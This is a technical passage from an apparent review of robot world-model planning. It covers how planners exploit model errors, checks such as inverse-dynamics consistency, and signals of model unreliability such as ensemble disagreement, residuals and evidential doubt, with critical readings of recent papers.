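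Errors on similar plans are rarely independent. If any two errors have correlation $\rho$, each one consists of a part that all candidates share and an individual part with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$. The shared part raises or lowers every score equally and can't change the ranking, so selection acts on the individual part alone:

| Candidates | Independent errors | $\rho=0.5$ | $\rho=0.9$ |
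|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.5\sigma$ | $1.1\sigma$ | $0.5\sigma$ |
| 100 | $2.5\sigma$ | $1.8\sigma$ | $0.8\sigma$ |
| 1,000 | $3.2\sigma$ | $2.3\sigma$ | $1.0\sigma$ |
| 2,500 | $3.5\sigma$ | $2.5\sigma$ | $1.1\sigma$ |

Correlation between the errors for different plans reduces the selection effect but doesn't make the predictions more accurate. If a box is missing from the model, the model overestimates the value of every plan that passes through the box by about the same amount. The error then has little effect on how these plans rank against each other, but the planner will rank all of them above stopping.

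Planners can also exploit model errors to get around a cost limit. Suppose every candidate plan would actually clear a shelf by 5 cm, the predicted clearance has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and the controller rejects any plan with a predicted clearance below 12 cm. Each plan has about a 1% chance of being accepted. Among 100 plans with independent errors, the chance that at least one is accepted is about 63%, and the planner will then execute an accepted plan because the controller has rejected the others.

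The calculation so far assumes the same $\sigma$ for every prediction. In practice the model is less accurate where it has little data, which makes selection more dangerous. Suppose 100 plans are equally good, but 90 cross familiar floor with $\sigma=1$ and ten cross a wet patch with $\sigma=3$. The highest-scoring familiar plan scores about 2.5 above its true value, and the highest-scoring wet one about 4.6 above. The planner therefore picks a wet-patch plan about nine times in ten, although only a tenth of the plans go there.

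*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends the standard statistical remedy, which is to shrink each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. If true returns vary between candidates with variance $\tau^2$ around a mean $m$, the best guess for a plan with prediction $\hat J$ is

$$m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\hat J-m).$$

When $\tau=\sigma$, only half of a plan's predicted advantage is real on average. Shrinking every score by the same factor doesn't change which plan ranks first, but it gives a more accurate estimate to compare with a cost limit or a fallback. To change which plan is chosen, the correction has to be larger for less certain plans, as it is with uncertainty penalties.

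The fraction also explains why a long search can be worse than a short one. In the early rounds, the candidates differ a lot, and most of the predicted differences are real. As the cross-entropy method narrows its sampling, the surviving plans become nearly equal in true quality, so $\tau$ shrinks. If the model's errors don't shrink as fast, the later rounds mostly favor plans that the model overrates. Replanning won't average these errors out, because a trained model makes the same mistake each time it receives the same state and plan.

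### Searches that end in worse plans

*Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) describes an early demonstration on a simulated chemical reactor with three valves and a pressure limit of 300 kPa. The researchers trained a neural network on data from conventional controllers, then used it to plan an increase in output from 100 to 130 kmol/h. The plan moved the valves abruptly. When they applied it without replanning, the reactor departed far from the predicted course and exceeded the pressure limit.

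How much the planner exploited the model's errors depended on the task and the search method. Boney and colleagues saw no exploitation on CartPole, which has a single control. On half-cheetah, which has more, a gradient-based optimiser drove the simulator into unstable states and failed completely, while the cross-entropy method still worked with the same models. The gradient method seems to have done worse because it is the more efficient optimiser. It performed well once the planning objective penalised trajectories unlike past experience.

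Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often planners produce plans that the model predicts will reach the goal but that fail when executed. They call such plans adversarial, although the planner's ordinary search produces them without an attacker. They tested the released trained networks of three latent world models, DINO-WM, JEPA-WM and LeWM. The tasks were to steer an agent through a door between two rooms (Wall and TwoRoom), cross a maze (PointMaze), push a block (PushT), move a cube with a robot arm (Cube) and position a jointed arm (Reacher). The planners were the cross-entropy method and model predictive path integral control (MPPI), and both scored each plan by its predicted distance from the goal in the model's latent space.

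To find them, Tian and colleagues executed the current plan after every round of search, always from the original starting state. On the Wall task with DINO-WM, the cross-entropy method drew 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds. Its success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30. When the search ran for 60 rounds, the success rate fell to 28%. The predicted distance from the goal fell throughout, but the true distance rose after round 11.

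They summarise such results in an adversarial rate, which is the share of problems that the final plan fails, among those that the plan solved after at least one round.

| World model and task | Planner | Solved at some round | Failed by the final plan | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 111 | 75 | 68% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 122 | 64 | 52% |
| LeWM, Reacher | Cross-entropy | 137 | 64 | 47% |
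| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 110 | 35 | 32% |
| LeWM, Cube | Cross-entropy | 152 | 25 | 16% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | Cross-entropy | 165 | 12 | 7% |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | Cross-entropy | 50 | 0 | 0% |

Of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, seven had rates from 14% to 68% and six had rates of 8% or less. A low rate does not necessarily indicate exploitation. A problem counts as solved if any of 30 plans succeeds, so some are solved by luck, and a later plan may fail on those by chance. The rate also leaves out problems that were not solved in any round, which could include those with the model's worst errors.

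The Wall result came from an error in the training data. In the released data, the agent moved two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both with a normal validation error, so its predicted positions changed half as much as they should have. The planner then selected very large actions because their predicted outcomes scored well. Fine-tuning on corrected positions reduced the adversarial rate from 52% to 5%, so a high rate is a reason to check the training data before making the planner more complex.

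Clipping every action to the range in the training data reduced the rate to 37% on Wall. It made no difference on Cube, because only 3% of the actions had left that range. The remaining plans combined actions within the range into a sequence that the model mispredicted.

Tian and colleagues also executed 50 candidates from single rounds on Wall to see how much of a predicted difference was real. At round 10, 85% of the difference in predicted distance between two candidates carried over to the true distance, compared with 44% at round 20. By the shrinkage formula, the true differences had nearly six times the variance of the errors at round 10 but less variance than the errors at round 20.

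Replanning hides much of this. The released protocol for Wall stops each search after ten rounds, before the plans deteriorate. The agent solves 54% of the problems with its first plan and 88% by its second. The navigation benchmark lets the agent recover with a second attempt, but a robot whose first plan runs it into a shelf may not get one.

### The round-trip check

In an adversarial plan, the planned actions often would not produce the movement that the model predicts. Tian and colleagues use this mismatch to improve the search. They train a small second network, an inverse-dynamics model, on recorded transitions to estimate the action that leads from one latent state to the next. During planning, this network estimates the actions from the predicted states, and the planner adds a penalty wherever the estimates differ from the planned actions. For example, if a plan commands a hard left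 turn but the predicted states show the robot going straight, the network estimates that the robot was steered straight, and the plan scores worse.

The models in the study predict one latent state for every block of five actions. Many different blocks connect the same two states, so no network could recover the individual actions. On tasks where movements add up, the two states do determine the sum of the actions in the block. The check therefore compares sums. With $S_t$ for the planned sum in block $t$, $g$ for the inverse-dynamics model and $\hat c(a)$ for the predicted distance from the goal, the planner minimises

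$$\hat c(a)+\lambda\,r(a),\qquad r(a)=\frac1H\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big\|g(\hat z_t,\hat z_{t+1})-S_t\big\|^2,$$

where $H$ counts blocks. The weight $\lambda$ adjusts in every round so that the penalty has a comparable influence on the ranking throughout. A genuine plan beats an adversarial one when $\lambda$ times the difference in their mismatches exceeds the model's mistaken preference for the adversarial plan.

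On Wall with DINO-WM, the check raised the final plan's success rate from 39% to 76% and reduced the adversarial rate from 52% to 10%. Success rose from 64% to 79% on Cube with LeWM, and from 56% to 94% for MPPI on Wall with JEPA-WM. The check doesn't require retraining the world model. With the cross-entropy method, it added 0.2% and 3.1% to planning time on Wall and Cube, respectively. On Wall, it also did better than a penalty on disagreement among five predictors, which reached 61% success.

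On Reacher the success rate rose only from 37% to 41%, probably because joint torques don't add up as simply as movements across a floor. The check did not significantly improve planners whose adversarial rate was already low, and some of their success rates were lower with it. On PushT with JEPA-WM, for example, the rate was 52% with the check and 67% without it. Tian and colleagues therefore advise against adding the check to such planners.

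The check has a more serious gap for collision avoidance. It can only detect predictions that don't fit the actions, so it misses those that fit the actions but leave out part of the world. If the latent state omits a box and the plan drives straight through it, the model predicts straight, unobstructed movement, the inverse model infers "straight" from that prediction, and the two agree. The check also can't distinguish braking then accelerating from accelerating then braking within a block, because both have the same sum. None of the benchmark tasks had a safety cost, so the published results show gains only in reaching goals.

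### Training on the planner's own trajectories

A designer can also try to correct the model in the states the planner reaches, rather than change the search. An agent that keeps learning from its own experience does this automatically, as the DreamerV3 work suggested. Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, test a deliberate version, Online World Modeling, with DINO-WM. The planner uses the model to find actions that connect the start and end of a recorded run. The procedure then executes those actions in the simulator, records the states that follow, and adds this corrected trajectory to the training data. The model trains further on the expanded data, and the cycle repeats.

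The measured gain was inconsistent. With replanning and Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, success rose from 68% to 88% on PointMaze but stayed at 76% on PushT and 80% on Wall. With Adam but no replanning, success on PointMaze fell from 24% to 14%. With the cross-entropy method, also without replanning, success rose from 78% to 90% on PushT but fell from 90% to 62% on PointMaze.

The PushT result is another case of objective mismatch. Before the extra training, the model's one-step error was higher on the planner's trajectories than on expert ones. Afterwards it was lower, so the training had corrected the errors it targeted, but gradient-based planning succeeded no more often. One plausible reason is that the corrected model has new errors elsewhere, which the next search finds.

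A second method from Parthasarathy and colleagues worked better and needs no simulator. It shifts the recorded states and actions slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error, and trains the model to still predict the recorded next state. With replanning and Adam, success reached 92% on PushT and 94% on both PointMaze and Wall. The training makes the predicted outcome vary more smoothly with the actions, which leaves fewer false optima where a gradient-based planner can get stuck. But it also trains the model to ignore small differences, so a designer should check that the shifts are smaller than the clearances needed near obstacles.

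The warehouse robot would need a simulator, or an open hall with foam blocks in place of shelves, to collect the planner's trajectories without real collisions.

### Predicted and true return against the amount of search

A designer can test any planner that improves its plan in rounds by executing the plan from each round, without access to the model's internals. The designer picks a set of starting states, including many close to obstacles and at full speed. Tian and colleagues suggest that about 50 problems are enough for a first look. From each state, the planner searches for twice its usual number of rounds, and the designer saves the plan after every round. The designer then runs each saved plan from the same starting state, in a simulator or a cleared space, without replanning. If outcomes are random, each plan needs several runs.

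The true return must be calculated with the same formula as the predicted return. If the planner adds $H$ predicted rewards to a critic's estimate of the final predicted state's value, the true return is the $H$ rewards received plus the critic's estimate at the state actually reached. Any gap between the two then comes from errors in the predicted states and rewards. Measuring the critic's errors requires a separate comparison with longer runs.

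Plotting the median predicted and true returns against the number of rounds gives two curves:

| Predicted return | True return | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises equally | No sign of exploitation at this amount of search |
| Rises | Rises more slowly | Some exploitation, but further search still improves the plan |
| Rises | Levels off or falls | Further search mostly selects model errors |
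| Too high from the first round, by a constant amount | Rises in parallel | The model is optimistic about all plans, and search doesn't make this worse |

A widening gap is the sign that the planner is exploiting the model's errors. The last pattern is a different fault, and changing the amount of search won't fix it, but it can be just as dangerous when the controller compares the prediction with a safety limit.

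Rare collisions may not change the median return, so a separate curve should show what share of the plans with no predicted collision actually collide after each round. Fifty starting states are too few to measure this, because even with no collisions in 50 independent runs, the true rate could be as high as about 6% at the 95% confidence level.

The test should use the same optimiser and starting guess as the deployed controller. Boney and colleagues point out that a planner that starts each search from its previous solution in effect searches for longer than its settings indicate. A test that starts every search afresh would therefore understate how much the deployed planner exploits the model's errors. A test in a simulator can only reveal errors where the world model differs from the simulator. If both assume a dry floor, for example, the curves will agree even when the real floor is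 wet.

If the true return peaks early, the simplest response is to stop the search there. The designer should choose the stopping point on one set of starting states and confirm it on another, since the round that scores best on the first set may do so partly by chance. On Wall, stopping early raised success from 39% to 56%, compared with 76% for the round-trip check. It brought no gain on TwoRoom.

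The whole test needs repeating whenever the model changes, even if the change lowers validation error. When Tian and colleagues recomputed some of the TwoRoom model's internal statistics, its validation error fell from 0.066 to 0.012, but its planner's adversarial rate rose from 7% to 10%.

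## Choosing a signal that the model is unreliable

Designers run the tests described so far before deployment, when they can execute a plan just to see whether it goes as predicted. In operation, the controller has to decide whether to trust a plan without knowing how it will turn out, so it monitors a trigger signal, a number that should rise when the model's predictions are going wrong. The controller can compute some signals before it acts, from the current state and a candidate action. Others compare a prediction with later sensor measurements, so they are available only after the robot has moved.

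A useful signal also has to be higher in bad situations than in good ones. A common measure of this is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the share of all pairs of one bad and one good situation in which the bad one has the higher signal. Suppose a designer records a signal in seven states. In three of them, the robot followed a plan that looked safe in the model and hit something, and the signal was 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. In the other four, the plan went well, and the signal was 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The first bad state has a higher signal than all four good ones, the second than three and the third than two. That is 9 of the 12 pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect signal has an AUC of 1, and random numbers average 0.5. If the AUC is below 0.5, the signal tends to be lower in bad situations, and a controller that relies on it will tend to use the model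 where it is unreliable.

### Ensemble disagreement

The most common signal comes from training several models instead of one. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, introduced a planner of this kind, called PETS. Each of its $K$ networks starts from different random weights and predicts a mean $\mu_k$ and a variance $\sigma_k^2$ for the next state. The variance of their combined prediction has two parts:

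$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2\;+\;\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^2 ,$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means. The first part represents randomness in the environment. The second is ensemble disagreement, an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Where data are plentiful, the networks learn nearly the same prediction, but where data are sparse, nothing forces them to agree. If the robot brakes for a tenth of a second from 2 m/s on dry floor, three networks might predict speeds of 1.79, 1.80 and 1.81 m/s, a standard deviation of 0.01. On a rarely visited wet patch they might predict 1.82, 1.90 and 1.98 m/s, a standard deviation of 0.07.

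PETS rolls each plan out many times through different networks and averages the returns, so a plan scores lower if only one network predicts a high return than if they all do. It doesn't use disagreement between the networks as a warning that the model is unreliable, but a controller can do this by measuring the disagreement before it acts. This requires running $K$ networks.

Disagreement can only reveal errors that differ between the networks. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Disagreement stayed low across the whole map because all the networks had learned the normal speed from the same data and made the same wrong prediction.

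A further problem with latent models is that ensemble disagreement can stay low while the prediction error grows. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the type of latent model that Dreamer agents use on four simulated tasks, with five training runs each. They added an ensemble of five networks that predict the next latent state, rolled the model out for 50 steps, and ran the same actions in the task's simulator. The error in the predicted body positions grew along the rollouts, but disagreement stayed low throughout rollouts from familiar states. In rollouts from unfamiliar states, disagreement started high and soon fell to the same low level.

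Berger and colleagues' proposed explanation is that latent predictions drift towards situations that the training data cover well, where the networks agree even though the real system is somewhere else. The predicted rewards were also too high on average. The evidence for the drift is a set of two-dimensional plots, which the researchers present as observations rather than definitive findings. Part of the fall in disagreement is also a selection effect, because the researchers picked the unfamiliar states for their high disagreement, and extreme values tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Selection can't explain why disagreement stayed low from familiar states while the error grew. With a latent model, a controller should therefore use the highest disagreement anywhere in the rollout, since the value at the last step may have returned to normal.

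Berger and colleagues note that earlier work found that disagreement does reflect the error accumulated along a rollout when models predict physical quantities, such as joint angles, directly. This is a reason to predict those quantities instead of a latent state when they can be measured.

### Learned predictive variance

Networks can also agree on a wrong answer because they are all too simple to represent the right one. *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (Abbas, Sokota and colleagues, 2020) calls this model inadequacy. More data doesn't remove it and can hide it, because the networks then settle on the same best approximation, which is still wrong.

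The variance $\sigma^2(x)$ that a single network predicts can reveal this kind of error. The network learns it together with the mean $\mu(x)$ by minimising

$$\frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\,\sigma^2(x)}+\frac12\log\sigma^2(x),$$

where $x$ is the input and $y$ the outcome that followed. A large variance shrinks the first term, and the second term keeps the network from predicting a large variance everywhere. For a given squared error, the loss is smallest when the variance equals that error. If a small network keeps misplacing the robot by 30 cm during hard braking, it can reduce its loss by predicting a standard deviation of 30 cm there. The controller can read this value before acting, at almost no extra cost.

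Abbas and colleagues compared learned variance with ensemble variance on Acrobot, a simulated two-link gymnast on a bar, using a network with four hidden units as the model. The agent used the model to compute training targets for its critic and gave less weight to rollouts with high uncertainty. With learned variance, it needed less experience to reach the same final performance as an agent without a model. With ensemble variance, it did about as well early on, but its performance then collapsed in many runs. Ensemble variance became less correlated with the true error during training, probably because the networks converged. A combination of both variances, from an ensemble of 20 such networks, followed the true error more closely than either did alone.

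These experiments concern planning during training, so they don't show how well the signals work as alarms on a moving machine. Learned variance reflected errors well within the range of the training data, but the loss doesn't train the network to predict high variance where it has no data. Learned variance also doesn't distinguish a model that is too simple from an environment that is random. If a person may step left or right, the predicted variance is high even if the model is perfect. This ambiguity matters less for a safety trigger than for deciding what data to collect, since a planner can't rely on the predicted position in either case.

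### The residual between prediction and observation

The most direct evidence of a wrong model is a prediction that didn't come true. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, kept the world model of a trained DreamerV3 agent running alongside its policy. At every step the model predicts the next 16 observations. When the real ones have arrived, the monitor computes the average absolute difference, or residual:

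$$e_t=\frac1{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\big|\hat x_{t+i}-x_{t+i}\big|.$$

In a test on a real 600-gram quadcopter flying around a square, the residual peaked when the quadcopter was hit with a broomstick and returned to its earlier level after the quadcopter had rebalanced. In simulation, the residual also rose when gravity was increased by half for a walking figure and when the gear ratio in a robot arm's elbow was tripled.

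Setting a threshold can be hard, as the arm example shows. While the arm was working normally and fetching a ball, the residual briefly reached about 1.5. After the fault, it rose from about 0.4 to about 1.0. A fixed threshold low enough to detect the fault would also have raised a false alarm during the normal reach. A threshold that depends on the phase of the task, or a separate threshold for each variable, would avoid this. Domberg and Schildbach suggest monitoring individual variables because some of the changes they tried were indistinguishable from noise in the overall average. They present example runs but no detection or false-alarm rates.

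Averaging the residual over 16 steps also delays the alarm. One step after the robot reaches a wet patch, only one of the 16 terms in the average reflects it. All 16 do after 1.6 s, when the robot has travelled up to 3.2 m. A one-step residual reacts within 0.1 s but is noisier. Both residuals can rise only once the robot is on the wet patch, whereas disagreement can, at least in principle, flag an action before the robot takes it.

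The size of a residual is an imperfect measure of danger. A large residual can be fairly easy to correct. Domberg and Schildbach give the example of a car, where this is true of an error in the direction of travel, while a sideways error is a bigger threat. The residual can also be small when there is danger. Like the round-trip check, a monitor that compares latent states misses a box that the encoder leaves out.

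They also assume that whatever is unfamiliar to the world model is unfamiliar to the policy, because both learned from the same data. If so, a high residual is also a reason to distrust the policy, which makes the policy a poor fallback.

Cao and Bansal turn the residual into a safety margin. Their filter records each prediction error, measured as the distance between the predicted latent state and the one inferred from the latest observation. It computes a radius that contains most of the recent errors and judges the next action by the least safe latent state within that radius of the prediction. In the slippery zone, the residual rose, the radius grew and the filter steered the car away in time. The other filters tested, including one based on disagreement, let the car collide.

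A theorem bounds how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, which is a weaker guarantee than a bound on collisions. The theorem assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs, and a slippery floor breaks that assumption. The filter also caps the radius at a value taken from the calibration runs, so a very large error can fall outside it.

### Evidence behind a prediction

A model's prediction can be precise whether it is based on a thousand recorded transitions or none. For example, a robot may have driven fast on straights and turned tightly at low speed, but never turned tightly at high speed. Its model can still predict a precise outcome for a fast, tight turn. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, describe LucidWM, a world model trained to output a measure of how much experience supports each prediction.

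It works with latent states made of categorical variables, each of which takes one of a fixed number of values. A standard model converts the network's scores for these values into probabilities. LucidWM converts the scores into nonnegative amounts of evidence, which add up to a total $S$. The doubt about a transition is

$$u=\frac{W}{W+S},$$

with $W=2$ as the weight of having no evidence. Doubt is 1 when $S=0$, 0.5 when $S=2$ and 0.01 when $S=198$. An extra term in the training loss pushes all evidence towards zero, and only recorded transitions push it back up. Doubt should therefore stay high for combinations of state and action that the data don't contain. Along a rollout, LucidWM multiplies the trust in each step, roughly $1-u$. With 5% doubt per step, trust falls to 57% after eleven steps.

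The controller can compute doubt for any candidate action before taking it, without extra parameters or network passes. Wen and colleagues tested LucidWM with four existing world models. In a maze, they opened a room that had been sealed during training and measured how well doubt, read after each observation, separated the new room from familiar places. Doubt had an AUC of 0.77 to 0.96, compared with 0.33 to 0.83 for an ensemble trained on the same latent states. On two of the four models, the ensemble's AUC was below 0.5, so it tended to rank the new room as more familiar than places seen in training. In another test, doubt raised an alarm before each of 20 falls, but if the falls were independent, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 14% at the 95% confidence level.

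The paper's best-known figure, a reduction from 362 to 190 steps in reaching a goal, comes from a single pair of runs with the same trained weights and random seed. In both runs, the agent walked into a dead end whose walls had been repainted after training. The version that ignored the doubt signal circled there until step 262, while the other turned back at step 24, after doubt had stayed above the alarm threshold for three frames. The dead end was not dangerous and its shape had not changed, so the alarm responded to novelty. Turning back helped because the repainted corridor happened to be a dead end. If it had been the only way to the goal, the same rule would have slowed the agent down.

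Across both altered mazes, 143 of 145 such interventions happened inside a changed room. This is a low rate of false alarms about novelty, but it doesn't measure how often the agent entered a changed room without an alarm, or how often novelty leads to failure. LucidWM also requires categorical latent states and its own training loss, so a designer can't add it to a finished model as they could a residual monitor.

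### A predictor trained on past failures

A designer can also train a classifier on recorded states and actions, labeled by whether a failure followed, to estimate the probability that an action leads to a failure. The classifier runs before the action and takes little compute, but it needs examples of failures, which the warehouse robot can collect safely only in a simulator or among foam blocks. It may miss kinds of failure missing from the examples.

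A classifier can also miss a familiar kind of failure if it is applied to predicted states. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows a model imagining a car driving into an obstacle that the car had never entered in the training data. When the car should hit the obstacle, it instead reappears in a safe place in the model's predicted image. A classifier applied to this image won't detect the collision. Applying the classifier to the measured current state avoids this problem, but then it can't predict failures further ahead than its training labels cover.

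### Disagreement and closeness to a hazard

The sharpest criticism of disagreement as a safety signal comes from a single-author workshop paper, Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*. Wang simulated a robot with a 32-beam lidar in a 10 m by 10 m arena containing eight fixed and four moving obstacles. Wang trained four kinds of world model on the same data and used each with the same planner, which compares 50 ten-step plans.

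In another case of objective mismatch, more accurate predictions didn't lead to better planning over 200 episodes per model. A recurrent latent model had half the prediction error of a plain network, but the two earned statistically equivalent rewards and collided in 12% and 14% of episodes. A model that corrects a physics formula collided in 18%. An ensemble of three such models had the second-lowest prediction error but the worst result, with collisions in 38% of episodes.

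Wang then kept the model and planner fixed and added a risk penalty with weight $\lambda$ to the planner's objective. One version penalised ensemble disagreement along the plan. The other three based the penalty on a collision predictor trained on past episodes, the time until the plan would bring the robot within 0.4 m of an obstacle, or the smallest lidar distance along the plan. The table gives the percentage of 200 episodes that ended in a collision.

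| | Disagreement | Collision predictor | Time to collision | Lidar distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda=0$ | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| $\lambda=1$ | 30 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| $\lambda=5$ | 34 | 14 | 11 | 1 |
| AUC for collisions | 0.60 | 0.97 | not given | 1.00 |

Collisions increased when disagreement was penalised, but decreased with the three other penalties. Wang proposes that this happened because model uncertainty and closeness to a hazard are different quantities. Disagreement is high where the model's predictions are uncertain, for instance in an open area with little data. A planner that avoids disagreement may therefore leave such an area for a familiar narrow passage, where nearby obstacles make the collision risk high even if the model predicts exactly what will happen. Over about 50,000 states, the correlation between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.108, and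 near moving obstacles it was −0.06.

The distinction is sound, because if the robot drives straight at a shelf it has seen many times, every network will predict the same impact. But the experiment is weaker evidence against using disagreement as a signal than a reader would think from its headline numbers.

The rise from 26% to 34% is an increase from 52 to 68 collisions, and Wang reports no test for it. An unpaired test on these counts gives $p\approx0.08$, so a difference at least this large would appear about one time in twelve even if the penalty had no effect. A paired test might be more sensitive because the episodes used the same layouts for every penalty, but the paper doesn't give the counts required for one. The correlations also don't explain a harmful effect. A value of −0.06 accounts for less than half a percent of the variation, and both the overall correlation and the AUC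 of 0.60 weakly suggest that the penalty should help.

The comparison also relied on disagreement to steer the planner around obstacles, which it couldn't do. Apart from the risk penalty, the planner's objective contains only the distance to the goal and the size of the actions, so only the penalty could account for obstacles. According to the appendix, the networks in the ensemble take the robot's own pose, velocity and action as input, so their disagreement can't depend on whether a box is in the way. The experiment therefore tests disagreement as a replacement for a collision cost, not as an addition to one or as a trigger for braking.

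The lidar penalty, by contrast, is close to the definition of a collision, which in this simulator means coming within 5 cm of an obstacle's edge. That explains its AUC of 1.00. The result helps a designer whose machine has such a sensor, but it is weak evidence about signals in general. The table also omits how often the robot reached its goal under each penalty. A robot that keeps away from everything would rarely collide, and Wang warns that too strong a penalty stops the robot from reaching its goal.

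Several details in the paper are inconsistent. The 26% baseline matches none of the four models' collision rates. The collision predictor's AUC of 0.97 is hard to explain, because according to the appendix it receives only pose, velocity and action, and the obstacles are in new random places in every episode. The paper reports 57,000 training transitions, but 200 episodes of at most 200 steps can contain only 40,000. It also describes the predictor's improvement from 26% to 14% as an order of magnitude, but this is a reduction of slightly less than half.

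Wang also limits the claim to tasks where the robot can't observe everything and a small change in action can turn a safe outcome into a failure. Wang says uncertainty penalties work better in fully observable tasks with smooth dynamics. The collision result comes from one simulated task and hasn't been tested with cameras.

### Where disagreement helps

Seo and colleagues use disagreement in addition to a known-failure signal. Their filter, UNISafe, gives each imagined state a safety margin

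$$\min\{\,\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\,\},$$

where $\ell(z)$ comes from a classifier trained on recorded failures and is negative in a failure, $u$ is ensemble disagreement, $\epsilon$ is the highest acceptable disagreement, and $\kappa$ is a positive scale factor. The margin becomes negative if either the classifier detects a failure or the networks disagree too much. The filter then looks for actions that keep the margin positive. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly counts leaving the region where the model is sufficiently certain as a failure.

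Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on three camera-based tasks in simulation and on a real robot arm, including pulling blocks from a Jenga tower. They report that it prevented failures even though the training data covered few of the possible failures. Disagreement suits this problem because a tower that topples in a new way takes the model outside its training data. But UNISafe was one of the filters that failed in Cao and Bansal's slippery zone, where the car's speed changed while the model's inputs still looked familiar.

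To set $\epsilon$, Seo and colleagues compute disagreement on held-out runs and choose a value above the disagreement for most familiar transitions. This procedure, called conformal prediction, guarantees a limit on false alarms for familiar transitions, but it doesn't bound how many unfamiliar transitions the threshold misses.

For the warehouse robot, these results suggest using each signal for a separate task. The measured distance to obstacles should be part of the safety cost, so that it limits plans whether or not the model is reliable. Disagreement can flag an unfamiliar plan before the robot starts it, and the one-step residual can detect a wet floor once the robot is on it. But if two independent signals each give a false alarm on 5% of decisions, a controller that reacts to either one will react wrongly on almost 10%.

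### Validating a signal by its outcomes

Wang recommends that designers test any signal against real outcomes before deployment. This advice is more robust than the collision experiment because it doesn't depend on which signal turns out to be best. Designers could adapt this test for the robot.

1. Define a bad outcome. If the label is simply "collision", the test favours signals that measure distance. A trigger should reveal wrong predictions that matter, so a better label is "the model predicted a safe plan, but executing it led to a collision or left too little room to stop".
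2. Collect held-out states and execute the planner's own plans from them, in a simulator or among foam blocks. Include changes that the model hasn't seen, such as a wet floor, a heavier load or moved shelves.
3. Record each signal as the controller would have it at the moment of decision. For a residual, this means using only errors from earlier steps.
4. Compute the AUC, first for all states and then separately for each range of speed and distance to obstacles.
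5. Reject weak signals. Wang's limits are an AUC of 0.65 or a correlation of 0.3.
6. Set the alarm threshold on one part of the data and measure missed and false alarms on another.
7. Keep checking the signal in operation.

The separate calculation in step 4 guards against signals that only repeat something obvious. Wen and colleagues encountered this problem when they used trust to discard the worst fifth of imagined steps. Over all steps, discarding the deepest ones worked as well. Trust showed an advantage only when they compared steps at the same depth. For the robot, a signal that rises with speed may have a good AUC because fast driving leads to more collisions, but the speedometer already provides that information.

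Wang's AUC limit of 0.65 is a rule of thumb. The signals in the experiment had AUCs of 0.60 and 0.97, so any limit between those values would have separated them. A reliable AUC estimate also requires enough bad outcomes. With 20 bad and 200 good states, all independent, a measured AUC of 0.65 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.51 to 0.79, so the signal could be almost useless. Taking several states from the same run would widen the interval.

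A signal with a good AUC can still raise many false alarms, because bad decisions are rare. Suppose one decision in 1,000 is bad, and the threshold catches 90% of bad decisions but also flags 5% of good ones. In 10,000 decisions, or about 17 minutes of driving, the alarm goes off for nine of the ten bad decisions and about 500 good ones, so fewer than one alarm in 50 is real. If each alarm triggers an emergency stop, the warehouse's staff will soon want to switch the system off. A milder response, such as slowing down, makes the same signal much more usable.

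The signal is harder to evaluate in operation than on the held-out test because when an alarm makes the robot brake, nobody finds out whether the abandoned plan would have failed. The remaining labels come mostly from decisions without an alarm, so an AUC computed from them alone is biased. To recover the missing labels, the designer can replay the abandoned plans in a simulator, or record alarms for a period without acting on them, on a machine that another safety system protects. The designer should also investigate every failure that happened without an alarm, since its outcome is already known. If the signal gets worse, Wang advises going back to one that the machine measures more directly, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle.

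## Relying less on the model before abandoning it

If most alarms are false, the controller needs a milder response than an emergency stop. It can keep using the world model but give less weight to the less reliable predictions. Designers do this either while training a policy or while the robot is acting. Caution during training can produce a better policy, but only methods applied while the robot is acting can respond to an alarm, because training is over by the time the robot meets a wet floor.

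### Training on short rollouts from real states

When an agent trains on imagined rollouts, model errors compound over the length of each rollout. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) therefore starts rollouts from states the agent has visited and stops them after $k$ steps, instead of running them from the beginning of the task to the end. Its algorithm, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), fits an ensemble of seven networks to the recorded transitions. For every real step, it draws 400 recorded states and rolls each out with the current policy, picking a network at random for each prediction. A model-free algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), then trains the policy and its critic on the imagined transitions.

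The reasoning behind MBPO is a bound on how far the policy's true return can fall below its return in these branched rollouts. Let $\epsilon_{m'}$ be the share of probability that the model misplaces per step in the states the new policy visits. Let $\epsilon_\pi$ be the largest share of probability by which the new policy's choice of action differs from that of the policy that collected the data. After combining two terms, the bound on the shortfall is

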